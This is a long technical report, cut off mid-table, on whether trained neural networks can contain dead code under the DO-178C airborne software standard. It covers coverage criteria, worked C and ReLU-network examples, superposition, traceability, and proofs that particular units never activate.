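# Whether a trained neural network can contain dead code

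## Dead code, deactivated code and the parts of a neural network

Dead code is a part of a program that stays in the product although nothing can run it. It is a nuisance in most software but a safety concern in software that helps to fly an aircraft, because nobody has tested it against a requirement, and a later change or a fault elsewhere might cause it to run. Developers of airborne software therefore have to look for it. They follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011 and which its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. The previous edition, DO-178B, dates from 1992. Aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178C as one way of showing that software is fit to fly.

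Engineers choose a neural network's size and layout, but a training procedure sets the numbers that determine what it computes, adjusting them until the outputs on example data are close enough to the desired ones. People who write about certification disagree over whether such a network can contain dead code. Many hold that it cannot, because each of its functions is spread over all the numbers at once (a distributed representation), leaving no separate part to find. Others think they can prove that certain parts do nothing. Much of the disagreement is about what "dead code" means, since engineers use the term in several incompatible ways.

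### The aviation procedure

Engineers begin with the written requirements and write test cases for each of them, some with normal inputs and some with abnormal ones. They run the tests and check that every requirement has at least one. They then measure structural coverage by recording which parts of the code ran during those tests. Any code that did not run is a coverage gap, which they must explain.

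In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA teaching text on the 1992 edition, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why the second step was included. Programmers make choices that the requirements leave open. A requirement to set x to twice y might be coded as 2 * y, y + y or y / 0.5, and a tester who works from the requirement does not know which. More seriously, tests written from requirements cannot confirm that the code does only what the requirements ask for. According to an RTCA clarification quoted in the tutorial, the drafters of the 1992 edition realised this and worried that code with no link to a requirement could produce unintended functions. They settled on structural coverage as a technically feasible answer. They claimed only that if the tests show that the intended functions work, and the coverage record shows that all the code is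 reachable and adequately tested, the two together give more confidence that there are no unintended functions.

Only tests that come from requirements count towards structural coverage under DO-178C. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the 2011 edition made this more explicit. A test written from the code just to run a line that did not run therefore earns no credit. The rule exists because people who write tests by reading the code tend to take the code's output as the expected answer. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

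DO-178C uses three measures of coverage. A project's obligations depend on its software level, where A is the most critical.

- Statement coverage (levels A to C): every statement in the program ran at least once.
- Decision coverage (levels A and B): every decision, such as the test in an `if`, came out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC (level A): the tests also showed each condition inside a decision changing the outcome independently.

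For the decision (A or B), two tests are enough for decision coverage, one with A true and B false and one with both false. Both would still pass if the programmer had left out B. MC/DC needs a third test, with A false and B true. For n inputs, MC/DC generally takes at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, trying every combination of 36 inputs takes about 69 billion tests, which would last nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

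### One line that did not run

Suppose the requirements for a pump are that it runs while the pressure sensor reads from 0 to 29 and stops from 30 upwards. A programmer writes this C function, which returns 1 to run the pump and 0 to stop it:

```c
int pump(int pressure, int mode)
{
    if (mode == 2)
        return 0;
    if (pressure < 30)
        return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

Two tests follow from the requirements. With mode 0, the function returns 1 at pressure 20 and 0 at pressure 40, so both tests pass. But they execute only four of the five statements and produce only three of the four decision outcomes, because `mode == 2` is never true and the `return 0` beneath it never runs.

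NASA's *SWE-189*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations for a gap like this, which match those in DO-178C. They might apply to the pump as follows.

- A requirement is missing. Mode 2 is maintenance mode, when a mechanic may have a hand in the pump. Everybody knew that the pump had to stop, and nobody wrote it down. The team writes the requirement and a test for it.
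- A test is missing. The requirement exists and the tester overlooked it. The team adds the test.
- The code is dead, or more broadly extraneous. Mode 2 belonged to an earlier product and nothing now needs it. The team removes the branch.
- The code is deactivated. Another aircraft model uses mode 2 and the manufacturer ships one program for both. The branch stays, but the team has to justify it and show that it cannot come on by accident in this aircraft.

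The coverage record is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a person has to check the requirements, the design and every call to the function. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) therefore tells the agency's engineers who review applications to check that the developer has categorized each piece of uncovered code correctly.

### Several meanings of "dead"

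*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) reproduces the DO-178C glossary entry for dead code. The entry defines it as executable object code (the machine-level form of the program) or data that exists because of a development error, traces to no requirement, and cannot be executed or used in any operational configuration. The branch in the pump function is therefore dead only if no caller in any configuration can pass the value 2.

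Suppose instead that some caller *can* pass 2, but still no requirement mentions it. The branch is then extraneous code but not dead code. The 2011 edition introduced this wider term, which includes dead code, for anything that a development error left behind, whether or not it can run. Developers normally remove extraneous code. Pothon records one exception: it may stay in the source if the developer demonstrates that it is absent from the executable and has procedures that keep it out of later releases.

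Unlike dead code, deactivated code is there on purpose. Pothon stresses that it traces to requirements, while NASA describes it as tracing to no requirement *for the current system*. These descriptions are compatible because the requirement usually belongs to another configuration. Developers must declare deactivated code in their plans, design a mechanism that prevents inadvertent activation, and develop the code itself as carefully as the rest. The FAA notes that under the 1992 edition some developers had attended only to the mechanism and neglected the code it deactivated. If no configuration will ever run the code, developers may build it at a lower software level or verify it less heavily.

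Code that does not run can exist for legitimate reasons. A 2010 draft from the international standards working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 lists defensive code that executes only after a hardware failure, diagnostic code that plays no part in operation, and parts of a library that an application does not need. The draft calls all of these dead code, but a DO-178C engineer would not, because no error produced them.

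A second definition comes from MISRA C, a set of coding rules widely used for safety-critical software in C. MISRA C calls code that cannot run "unreachable code" and reserves "dead code" for "any operation that is executed but whose removal would not affect program behaviour". A line that adds zero to a number is dead in this sense, even though it runs. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* notes that traditional usage was different, with "dead code" meaning code that cannot run and "useless code" meaning code that runs to no effect. Some writers do not separate the two. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, for example, puts functions that nobody calls, results that nobody uses and branches that the current configuration cannot reach under one heading.

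Bagnara and colleagues call the MISRA kind *effectless code* to avoid the clash, and this report uses their term. "Dead code" below always has its DO-178C meaning.

### What full coverage proves

The distinction matters because the two kinds of code call for very different evidence. Bagnara and colleagues, two of whom sit on MISRA working groups, argue that full statement coverage shows that a program has no unreachable code, provided the tests use only inputs the real program can receive.

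The condition about inputs means that the tests have to exercise the whole system. A test of the pump function in isolation could call it with mode 2 and cover the missing line, but the line would still never run in the full program if no other part of it passes a 2. A line that did not run during the tests may still be reachable, because the tests may have missed it.

They find no comparable method for effectless code. To prove that a program contains none, an engineer would have to show that removing any operation or combination of operations would change the program's behaviour on some input. Checking operations one at a time is not enough. If one line adds 1 to a counter and a later line subtracts it, deleting either line alone may break the program, even though deleting both changes nothing. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program.

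Checking each combination then means deciding whether two programs behave identically on all inputs, which no algorithm can do in general. If such an algorithm existed, it could also decide whether any program P always halts. We would alter P so that it returns 1 wherever it would have finished, and compare it with a program that only returns 1. The two are equivalent exactly when P finishes on every input. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary programs. Testing does not help either, because the set of possible inputs is typically infinite. Bagnara and colleagues write that, of the 37 MISRA C:2012 rules that no algorithm can fully check, the ban on effectless code is the only one for which there is no practicable way to prove compliance.

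They add that a complete ban would be undesirable even if engineers could enforce it. For example, a loop that sends a byte one bit at a time shifts a mask after each bit. The shift after the last bit has no effect, but removing it would make the code worse. They propose a weaker rule, under which developers minimise code that has no effect and no justification.

An engineer can still prove that a particular piece of code is effectless. AdaCore gives an example of a small procedure in which a late `if` statement sets the result to true or false regardless of what happened earlier. All the statements before it are effectless, those after it are unreachable because both branches return, and the company's analysis tool reports both problems. But for programs in general, an engineer cannot be sure that no other effectless code remains.

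In aviation, even the positive result for unreachable code applies only to the form of the program on which the engineers measured coverage, and a compiler may add instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that, for some logic-heavy code, tests that cover every source statement might cover 75 per cent or less of the statements in the object code. The DO-178C definition concerns the object code, so at level A developers must separately verify whatever the compiler and similar tools added.

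Statement coverage also doesn't show whether all of a program's data is used. If a program looks up values in a table of a thousand entries, three tests might run every statement but read only three entries. The definition of dead code includes data that the program can never use, but statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC all track the flow of control from one statement to the next. Other criteria track the flow of data, but Hayhurst and colleagues note that the 1992 objectives didn't explicitly include any. The standard does have an objective on coupling, which is how components pass data and control to each other, but this checks interfaces and would not find an unused table entry.

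Coverage doesn't prove that a line which ran does only what it should. Hayhurst and colleagues give a fragment that divides z by x if x exceeds 1 *and* y equals 0. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs the division. If the programmer had typed *or* by mistake, the same test would have run the same statements and produced the same result, but the program would later have divided by zero when x and y were both 0. MC/DC is meant to catch such mistakes in the logic of a decision. It is less useful if, say, the pressure sensor in the earlier example reports −1 when its wire breaks. Since −1 is less than 30, the function starts the pump. The requirements don't include this behavior, so it is unintended functionality, in a line that the first test had already covered. A good tester might think of trying an out-of-range reading, but there would be no gap in the coverage record to prompt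 it.

### Weights, units and a small network

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products together with one further number called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice of activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

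ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Without some such bend in the middle, any stack of units would collapse into a single weighted sum. With it, a unit can contribute on some inputs and stay silent on others. A network with one layer of these units between input and output computes

y = W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2

Here x is the list of inputs and y is the output. W1 is a table of weights with one row for each unit, and b1 holds the units' biases. W2 holds the weights that multiply the units' outputs in the final sum, and b2 is a bias added to that sum. Training sets W1, b1, W2 and b2.

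The following network has two inputs and four units and is small enough to work through by hand. Its input domain, the set of inputs that claims about the network cover, is every pair x1, x2 with both values from 0 to 1.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 0.1)

h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9)

y = h1 + h2 + h3 + 10·h4

In the general formula, the rows of W1 are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The biases b1 are −0.5, 0, −0.1 and −1.9, the output weights W2 are 1, 1, 1 and 10, and b2 is 0.

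When x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the first unit computes 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6, which is positive, so h1 = 0.6. The second unit gives h2 = 0.5. The sums in the third and fourth units are −1.2 and −0.8, so ReLU turns both into zero. The output is y = 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 + 10·0 = 1.1.

A C function that performs this calculation is barely longer than the one for the pump:

```c
double network(const double x[2])
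{
    double y = b2;
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++) {
        double z = W1[i][0]*x[0] + W1[i][1]*x[1] + b1[i];
        if (z > 0)
            y += W2[i] * z;
    }
    return y;
}
```

The single input just worked out runs every statement in the source code. It also makes the test `z > 0` true for the first two units and false for the other two, and the loop condition takes both values. Each decision contains only one condition, so this one test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, which is all the structural coverage that DO-178C demands of decisions in level A software. But the seventeen numbers in the four tables determine what the network does, and the coverage record does not show whether the network needs them all. Researchers have tried to address this with coverage measures that count neurons instead of statements.

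DO-178C has a provision for parameter data items, which are numbers that developers keep separate from the program. Pothon reports that developers must verify that a file of these items has the structure and values its requirements specify and contains no unintended element. A file of trained weights looks like a parameter data item, but its values are hard to verify this way because an optimisation procedure chose them and no engineer wrote a requirement for any single one.

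The definition of dead code also fits awkwardly. The function above reads the thirteen numbers in W1, b1 and b2 each time it runs, so on a literal reading none of them is dead data. It reads a unit's output weight in W2 only when that unit's sum is positive, so the weight would go unused if the sum never rose above zero on any input the program can receive. But that depends on how the programmer wrote the loop. A version that multiplied W2[i] by ReLU(z) on every pass would compute the same y and read all seventeen numbers. If an engineer could delete a unit without changing y anywhere in the input domain, the numbers that the program reads for that unit would be closer to effectless code, whose absence Bagnara and colleagues consider unprovable. Only part of their argument applies here. The halting proof relies on programs that might run for ever, and this one always stops after four passes.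 The part about combinations does apply, since four units give fifteen sets that an engineer might try to delete, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

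## The view that a trained network has no dead code

Writers who hold that a trained network has no dead code rely on three claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is that the program that evaluates a network does the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test runs all of it. The second is that training spreads each function over many units, so deleting a unit disturbs several functions at once. The third is that no requirement corresponds to a single weight, so engineers cannot separate the weights that some requirement calls for from the rest.

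If all three claims are true, the search that DO-178C prescribes would find nothing in a network. But the claims need different kinds of evidence, and the best-supported one is the least relevant to whether a network contains unnecessary parts.

### One test runs all the code

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel make the execution argument in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), which examines whether existing standards would allow a neural network in level D software, the least critical level that carries any obligations. They observe that a typical network has very simple control flow and that its behaviour depends on arrays of weights. Developers can therefore achieve statement, decision and MC/DC coverage, but these measures are "not representative" for such code, and developers need other ways to look for unintended functionality.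 This problem does not affect the paper's main conclusion, that a network can meet every level D objective, because level D does not require structural coverage.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, made the same argument at the European Rotorcraft Forum in Venice. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they write that structural coverage loses its power to discriminate because all neurons are "exercised to some degree on every input", and that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

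The observation about a single test goes back at least to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which describes a tool that generates test inputs for neural networks. Pei and colleagues report that, for most of the networks they tried, one randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons. Dmitriev and colleagues quote only the half of the paper's sentence that is about code.

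They also ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks, which recognised digits or photographs, steered a car, or detected malicious PDF files and Android apps. Every line of the Python code ran in all fifteen cases. They counted a neuron as activated only if its output, rescaled where necessary to run from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75 on at least one input. The share of activated neurons ranged from 0.3 per cent in one photograph classifier to 33.1 per cent in one digit recogniser. Many of the other neurons may have produced smaller outputs that still mattered, so these figures do not show that most of each network was idle.

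"Exercised" can mean two things. The program runs a unit's code whenever it computes the unit's weighted sum, but the unit activates only if that sum is large enough. When the four-unit network received the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.3, the program computed all four sums, but two of the units output zero. The statement by Bezzecchi and colleagues is correct if "exercised" means that the program has computed the neuron's sum, but wrong if it means that the neuron has contributed to the answer.

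Even as a claim about code, the argument depends on how the programmer wrote the loop. If both inputs to the four-unit network are 0.1, the four sums are −0.3, 0, −0.3 and −1.7. None is above zero, so the line that adds to y never runs, and this test does not even achieve statement coverage. If the loop instead multiplies every unit's output by its weight, including outputs of zero, any single input runs every statement. If the programmer wrote ReLU itself as an `if`, decision coverage would still need at least one sum above zero and one that is zero or below.

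In a program of that kind, one realistic input runs every statement and uses every weight, so people who say that such a network has no dead code are right.

The claim that a network executes all of its code would be just as true of a network with obvious waste. Suppose an engineer adds a fifth unit to the four-unit network and gives it an output weight of zero. The new unit can never change y, but the program still computes it every time, so the coverage record still shows 100 per cent. The unit is effectless rather than dead, and no coverage record could reveal that it has no effect. The execution claim therefore cannot support the conclusion, which some readers may draw, that the network needs everything it computes.

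### Deleting a unit disturbs several functions

The influence claim does bear on what the network needs. It rests on the idea of a distributed representation, which Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out in a 1986 book chapter. In such a representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In the simplest alternative, each unit stands for one thing, so an engineer could remove that thing by deleting its unit.

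Researchers now usually put this in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Suppose that a landing system has two of them. Feature a is the presence of a runway, which the system needs. Feature b is the presence of a certain type of hangar, which happened to stand beside the runways in the training photographs and which no requirement mentions. The network stores them in two units, u and v:

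u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

The next layer recovers both features by reading the units in combination:

a = (u + v)/√2

b = (u − v)/√2

These units are linear, with no ReLU, because v must be negative when b is larger than a. An engineer who wants to remove the hangar feature might try three deletions.

| Deletion | Readout of a becomes | Readout of b becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Set u to zero | (a − b)/2 | (b − a)/2 |
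| Set v to zero | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Delete the readout of b | a | no longer computed |

The influence claim is most persuasive here, because neither unit holds b alone and deleting either one damages a. With u set to zero, a runway that should register as 1 registers as 0.5, and a hangar beside it lowers the reading to 0. The hangar had no effect on the runway reading before the deletion, so the engineer has given the system a new function while trying to remove an unwanted one.

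But the table's last row shows a clean removal. The engineer deletes the two weights that combine u and v into b, without changing the readout of a. The next layer then needs only one number from the pair, so a single unit holding a could replace both. The original network therefore did contain something removable, but it was spread across both units. The example shows only that units can be the wrong things to delete.

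The removal was clean because the two features lie at right angles and so do not interfere with each other. With u and v as axes, a lies along (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of arrangement as a rotation. Each unit responds to several features, which makes it polysemantic, but there are still as many directions as features.

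Superposition is a harder case, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The paper connects the idea to older work on distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning.

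The smallest case has two nonnegative features, a and b, and one unit with value h = a − b. The next layer estimates a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are exact if only one feature is present, but if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the estimates are 0.6 and 0. Shi and colleagues report that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout can recover nearly all the variance in each, while the best linear readout recovers only half.

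If the engineer deletes the readout of b here, the readout of a is still ReLU(a − b), so a hangar in view still weakens the reading for the runway. To remove b completely, the engineer has to keep it from reaching h by changing the earlier layers that compute it, and those layers may mix features too. So the reply that refuted the influence claim in the rotated example may not refute it in superposition.

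Even the toy models vary in how much they share their units. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

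In an idealised version of that pentagon, deleting a unit affects some features more than others. Suppose the pentagon is regular, one feature points exactly along the first unit's axis, and the network reads each feature back along its own direction. Deleting the second unit then leaves that feature's reading unchanged. Of the other four features, two fall from 1 to about 0.10 when each is present alone, and two fall to about 0.65. Deleting the first unit instead would reduce the reading of the feature on its axis to zero. Deleting either unit therefore damages several functions at once, but deleting the second does not damage all of them.

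Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear which of their results carry over to larger networks. They expect activation functions, which act on each unit separately, to encourage features to line up with units, and a shortage of units to have the opposite effect. Many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly detect one thing, such as a curve, but such units seem to be rare in large language models.

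The 2024 review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites 2023 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included units dedicated to a single high-level feature. The influence claim could therefore be true of one layer and false of another in the same network. The review also cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that supports the claim. Random starting weights can leave some units polysemantic even when there are more units than features, so a designer cannot count on keeping features apart by making the network larger.

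According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If that holds in practice, unintended functionality will be harder to find, because a behaviour that testers have overlooked probably depends on features that seldom occur in their tests, and those features are the most likely to share units with something the aircraft needs.

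Both replies to the influence claim, the clean deletion of a readout and the existence of dedicated units, depend on the engineer knowing which features the network has. The features were given in the landing example, but in a trained network researchers usually have to estimate them. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a small number of directions at a time. Shi and colleagues urge caution about the results, citing a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Even a good description of a feature does not show that the network uses it. To support that claim, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

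The influence claim has to meet the same standard. A common argument for it, that units respond to several unrelated things, is not enough because a later layer may ignore some or all of those responses. Experimenters can test the claim by making deletions and checking whether each one disturbs several functions.

The execution and influence claims are also in tension in the literature. Pei and colleagues, whose *DeepXplore* supplied the figure for the single test, believed nearly the opposite of the influence claim. They justified counting neurons by saying that each one tends to extract a specific feature independently instead of collaborating with others. A writer can consistently accept their measurement and reject their view of neurons, but can't cite *DeepXplore* as support for the idea that functions are spread over the whole network.

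### No requirement stands behind a weight

In ordinary software, a trace is often just a comment above a function that names the requirement it implements. According to Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, engineers who cannot trace a piece of code to a requirement may discover that it is unnecessary or, worse, that it adds unwanted functionality. A missing trace is thus one of the main signs of dead and extraneous code.

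Aravantinos and Diehl argued that a network removes this clue. Under DO-178C, developers refine broad requirements into low-level ones, from which a programmer can write code without further information. Engineers use a network to recognise pedestrians because attempts to break that task into low-level requirements have failed. Training then produces values in memory and leaves the engineers' code unchanged. Software could trace each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl saw no use in this, because nobody at the time could interpret the role of a single neuron.

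They suggested tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each new version of a network would be linked to the one before, with a score showing it was better. They also considered limiting the changes developers could make between versions, for example to adding one layer at a time. With such a record, developers could give some reason for each layer, but not for a particular unit within it. The SAFECOMP 2019 conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer called it immature, but later writers have described the problem in much the same way.

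Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, write that the usual process links requirements to lines of code partly to check for extraneous code. The process breaks down for a network because the network's function lies in a large set of parameters. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, trace requirements to the training data instead and treat the data as the low-level requirements. They concede that this leaves a gap between what the requirements specify and how the trained system behaves.

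Dmitriev and colleagues propose instead that the trained network itself serve as the low-level requirements for the code. Every number in the program can then be traced to the same number in the trained model, but nobody can say which higher-level requirement made that number necessary. The arrangement works at level D, where the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements. At higher levels, the question of why each number is necessary would arise again.

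The traceability claim is true, but it does not show that a network contains dead code. In the pump function, the missing requirement for mode 2 was informative because the other statements did have a requirement behind them. No weight in a network has a requirement of its own, so the lack of one cannot distinguish a useless weight from a useful one. An engineer who insisted on a separate requirement for each number would have to reject all seventeen in the four-unit network, and removing them would remove the function. If one requirement for the whole function were enough, the engineer would have to accept all seventeen, along with the useless fifth unit if somebody had added it.

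Conventional programs can also contain numbers like this. Design software can compute all of a digital filter's coefficients together from one requirement on how the filter should respond to different frequencies, so no coefficient has its own requirement. A number that can't be traced to its own requirement is therefore not necessarily defective. But an engineer can calculate the filter's response from its coefficients and compare it with the requirement at every frequency. A network that processes images can't be checked this way, because no one has written a requirement that gives the correct output for every image a camera might take.

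The lack of traces doesn't remove the underlying worry about unintended behaviour, either. Luettig and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA supports as a flexible alternative to fixed objectives. One of its three properties, innocuity, requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour has "no unacceptable impact". Their test case was a small system that uses current and voltage to recognise which type of LED someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. They report that even for this system, developers were uncertain whether they had covered every potential source of unintended behaviour.

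### Which claims are matters of definition

The execution claim follows from the form of the program and doesn't require an experiment. If the code performs every multiplication on every pass, a single input will run all of it. Whether the network therefore has no dead code depends on the definition. Under the DO-178C definition it has none, but it may still contain code that has no effect.

The traceability claim is also largely definitional, since it depends on what counts as a requirement and how small a part of the product needs one. Its one empirical premise is that nobody can interpret the role of an individual neuron. Aravantinos and Diehl limited this premise to the methods available at the time, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 suggest that it was never true of every neuron.

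Of the three claims, only the influence claim is entirely empirical. It may be true of some networks or layers and false of others, and it depends on the input domain, because a unit that matters on one set of inputs may not matter on another. It is also the only claim that could show that every part of a network has an effect, but it would have to hold for every unit and every combination of units.

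The claim that every weight affects every output, which people sometimes use to summarize this view, is too strong for networks with ReLU units. Pei and colleagues themselves point out that a neuron has no influence on later neurons when its output is zero, and a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. On such an input, a small enough change to any of the weights in that sum leaves the network's output unchanged.

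## The view that some units are provably dead

When the four-unit network receives the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.3, the weighted sums in h3 and h4 are negative, so both units output zero. Their output weights could be any numbers, and y would still be 1.1. Their incoming weights and biases could change too, as long as both sums stayed at or below zero. For this input, eight of the network's seventeen numbers make no difference.

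The network may need those eight numbers for another input, so this alone does not refute the claim that a trained network uses all its parts. Researchers who work on exact compression, which shrinks a network without changing its outputs, make the stronger claim that they can prove some units output zero on every input the network can receive.

### Dead on which inputs

A unit is dead if somebody has proved that it outputs zero for every input in the stated domain. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) also defines a dead neuron in terms of the network's whole input domain.

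The third unit of the small network is dead. The sum entering h3 is −x1 − x2 − 0.1, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when both are 0, where it equals −0.1, and smallest when both are 1, where it equals −2.1. It never rises above zero, so h3 is always 0, and the shorter formula

y = h1 + h2 + 10·h4

gives the same answer as the original at every point of the domain. The deletion is an exact removal, and it takes four of the seventeen numbers with it.

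The C function given earlier still computes the sum for h3 on every pass, so that computation is effectless rather than dead. But the function never reads h3's output weight, so the weight meets part of the DO-178C definition of dead code. Whether the weight also results from a "development error" is debatable, since the training procedure may have worked as intended.

If each input can instead range from −1 to 1, the sum entering h3 reaches 1.9 when both inputs are −1, so the unit is alive. The other three units all output zero there, so y is 1.9 with h3 and 0 without it. The network is the same as before, and only the assumed range of its inputs has changed. A sensor fault that sent −1 on both inputs would also activate h3. A fault elsewhere could therefore activate a dead unit, which is also a worry with dead code. Deleting h3 removes that risk, but the network then outputs 0 for the faulty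 input, and the proof that h3 is dead is no reason to think 0 is safer than 1.9.

A unit that is dead on one domain is also dead on any smaller domain inside it, but a unit that outputs zero on a sample of inputs may still be active elsewhere in the domain. The sum entering h4 is positive only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, in a corner that covers 0.5 per cent of the square of possible inputs. If a tester draws a hundred inputs uniformly at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that they all miss that corner and h4 looks exactly like h3. But h4 is only dormant in those tests, not dead, because deleting it changes y from 2.5 to 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

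### Other exact removals

Engineers can also remove some active units. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and its successor, *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* by Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), describe how to delete dead units and merge certain active ones. Only the last of the main cases below depends on ReLU.

- If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, nothing later depends on it, and the engineer deletes it.
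- If all of its incoming weights are zero, its output is constant. The engineer deletes it and adds its constant contribution to the biases in the next layer.
- If two units have the same incoming weights and the same bias, they always agree. The engineer keeps one and gives it the sum of their outgoing weights.
- If several units are active on every input in the domain, ReLU never alters their sums, and an engineer can sometimes express one of them through the others.

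In an example of the last case, three units compute x1 + 1, x2 + 1 and x1 + x2 + 1 on the original domain. All three sums are always positive, and the third equals the first plus the second minus 1. To delete the third unit, the engineer adds its outgoing weight to those of the other two and subtracts it from the next bias. If every unit in a layer is always active, the layer only does linear arithmetic, and the engineer can fold it into the next one. Serra and colleagues do not expect that to happen in practice except on a very small domain.

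A list like this might be incomplete, but for one kind of network Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that nothing is missing. His networks have a single hidden layer and use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a1·tanh(b1·x + c1) + … + ah·tanh(bh·x + ch)

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates the result. The network is reducible if some a is zero, if some b is zero, if two units share the same b and c, or if one unit's b and c are the negatives of another's. The last condition covers 2·tanh(3x + 1) + 5·tanh(−3x − 1), which equals −3·tanh(3x + 1). If none of the four conditions holds, no network of this kind with fewer units computes the same function on all real inputs.

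Bagnara and colleagues found no practical way to prove that an ordinary program contains no effectless code. Here an engineer can prove the equivalent for units by checking them individually and in pairs. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that repeats the four reductions until none applies. Repeating them also removes units that cancel each other, such as 2·tanh(3x + 1) and −2·tanh(3x + 1). Deleting either one alone changes the function, but merging them produces a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, and the next round deletes that unit.

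However, the conditions require exact coincidences, so weights chosen at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of meeting any of them. Farrugia-Roberts replies that training does not choose weights at random and may favour networks that a smaller one could match, but leaves the question of how often training comes close to future experiments. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts shows that there is an efficient way to find the smallest exact equivalent of a one-layer tanh network, but that finding how small a network could match some nearby setting of the weights is NP-complete, which means that no fast general algorithm for it is known.

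Dead ReLU units don't depend on such a coincidence. If an engineer changed each of h3's incoming numbers by 0.05, up or down, the unit's sum would still be negative everywhere in the domain.

### How to prove that a unit is dead

Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. To find the largest value a sum can take, the engineer sets each input with a positive weight to its maximum and each input with a negative weight to its minimum. Swapping the maximums and minimums gives the smallest value. If the largest value is zero or less, the unit is dead. If the smallest is zero or more, ReLU never changes the sum, so the unit counts as always active. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives an example of a network with four inputs between −1 and 1 and four units. One unit adds 2 to a single input, so its sum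 lies between 1 and 3 and it is always active. The sums in the other three units can be positive or negative.

In the first layer these intervals are exact, as long as each input can vary independently. In later layers they can be too wide, because units that share inputs do not vary independently. Suppose the small network had a second layer with a unit k = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2). On the original domain h1 lies between 0 and 1.5 and h2 between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 for k's sum and cannot show that k is dead. But h1 and h2 cannot reach their maximums together, because h1 reaches 1.5 only when both inputs are 1, and h2 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

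To settle the matter, the engineer can split the problem according to whether each earlier unit is on or off.

| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 equals | Largest value in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
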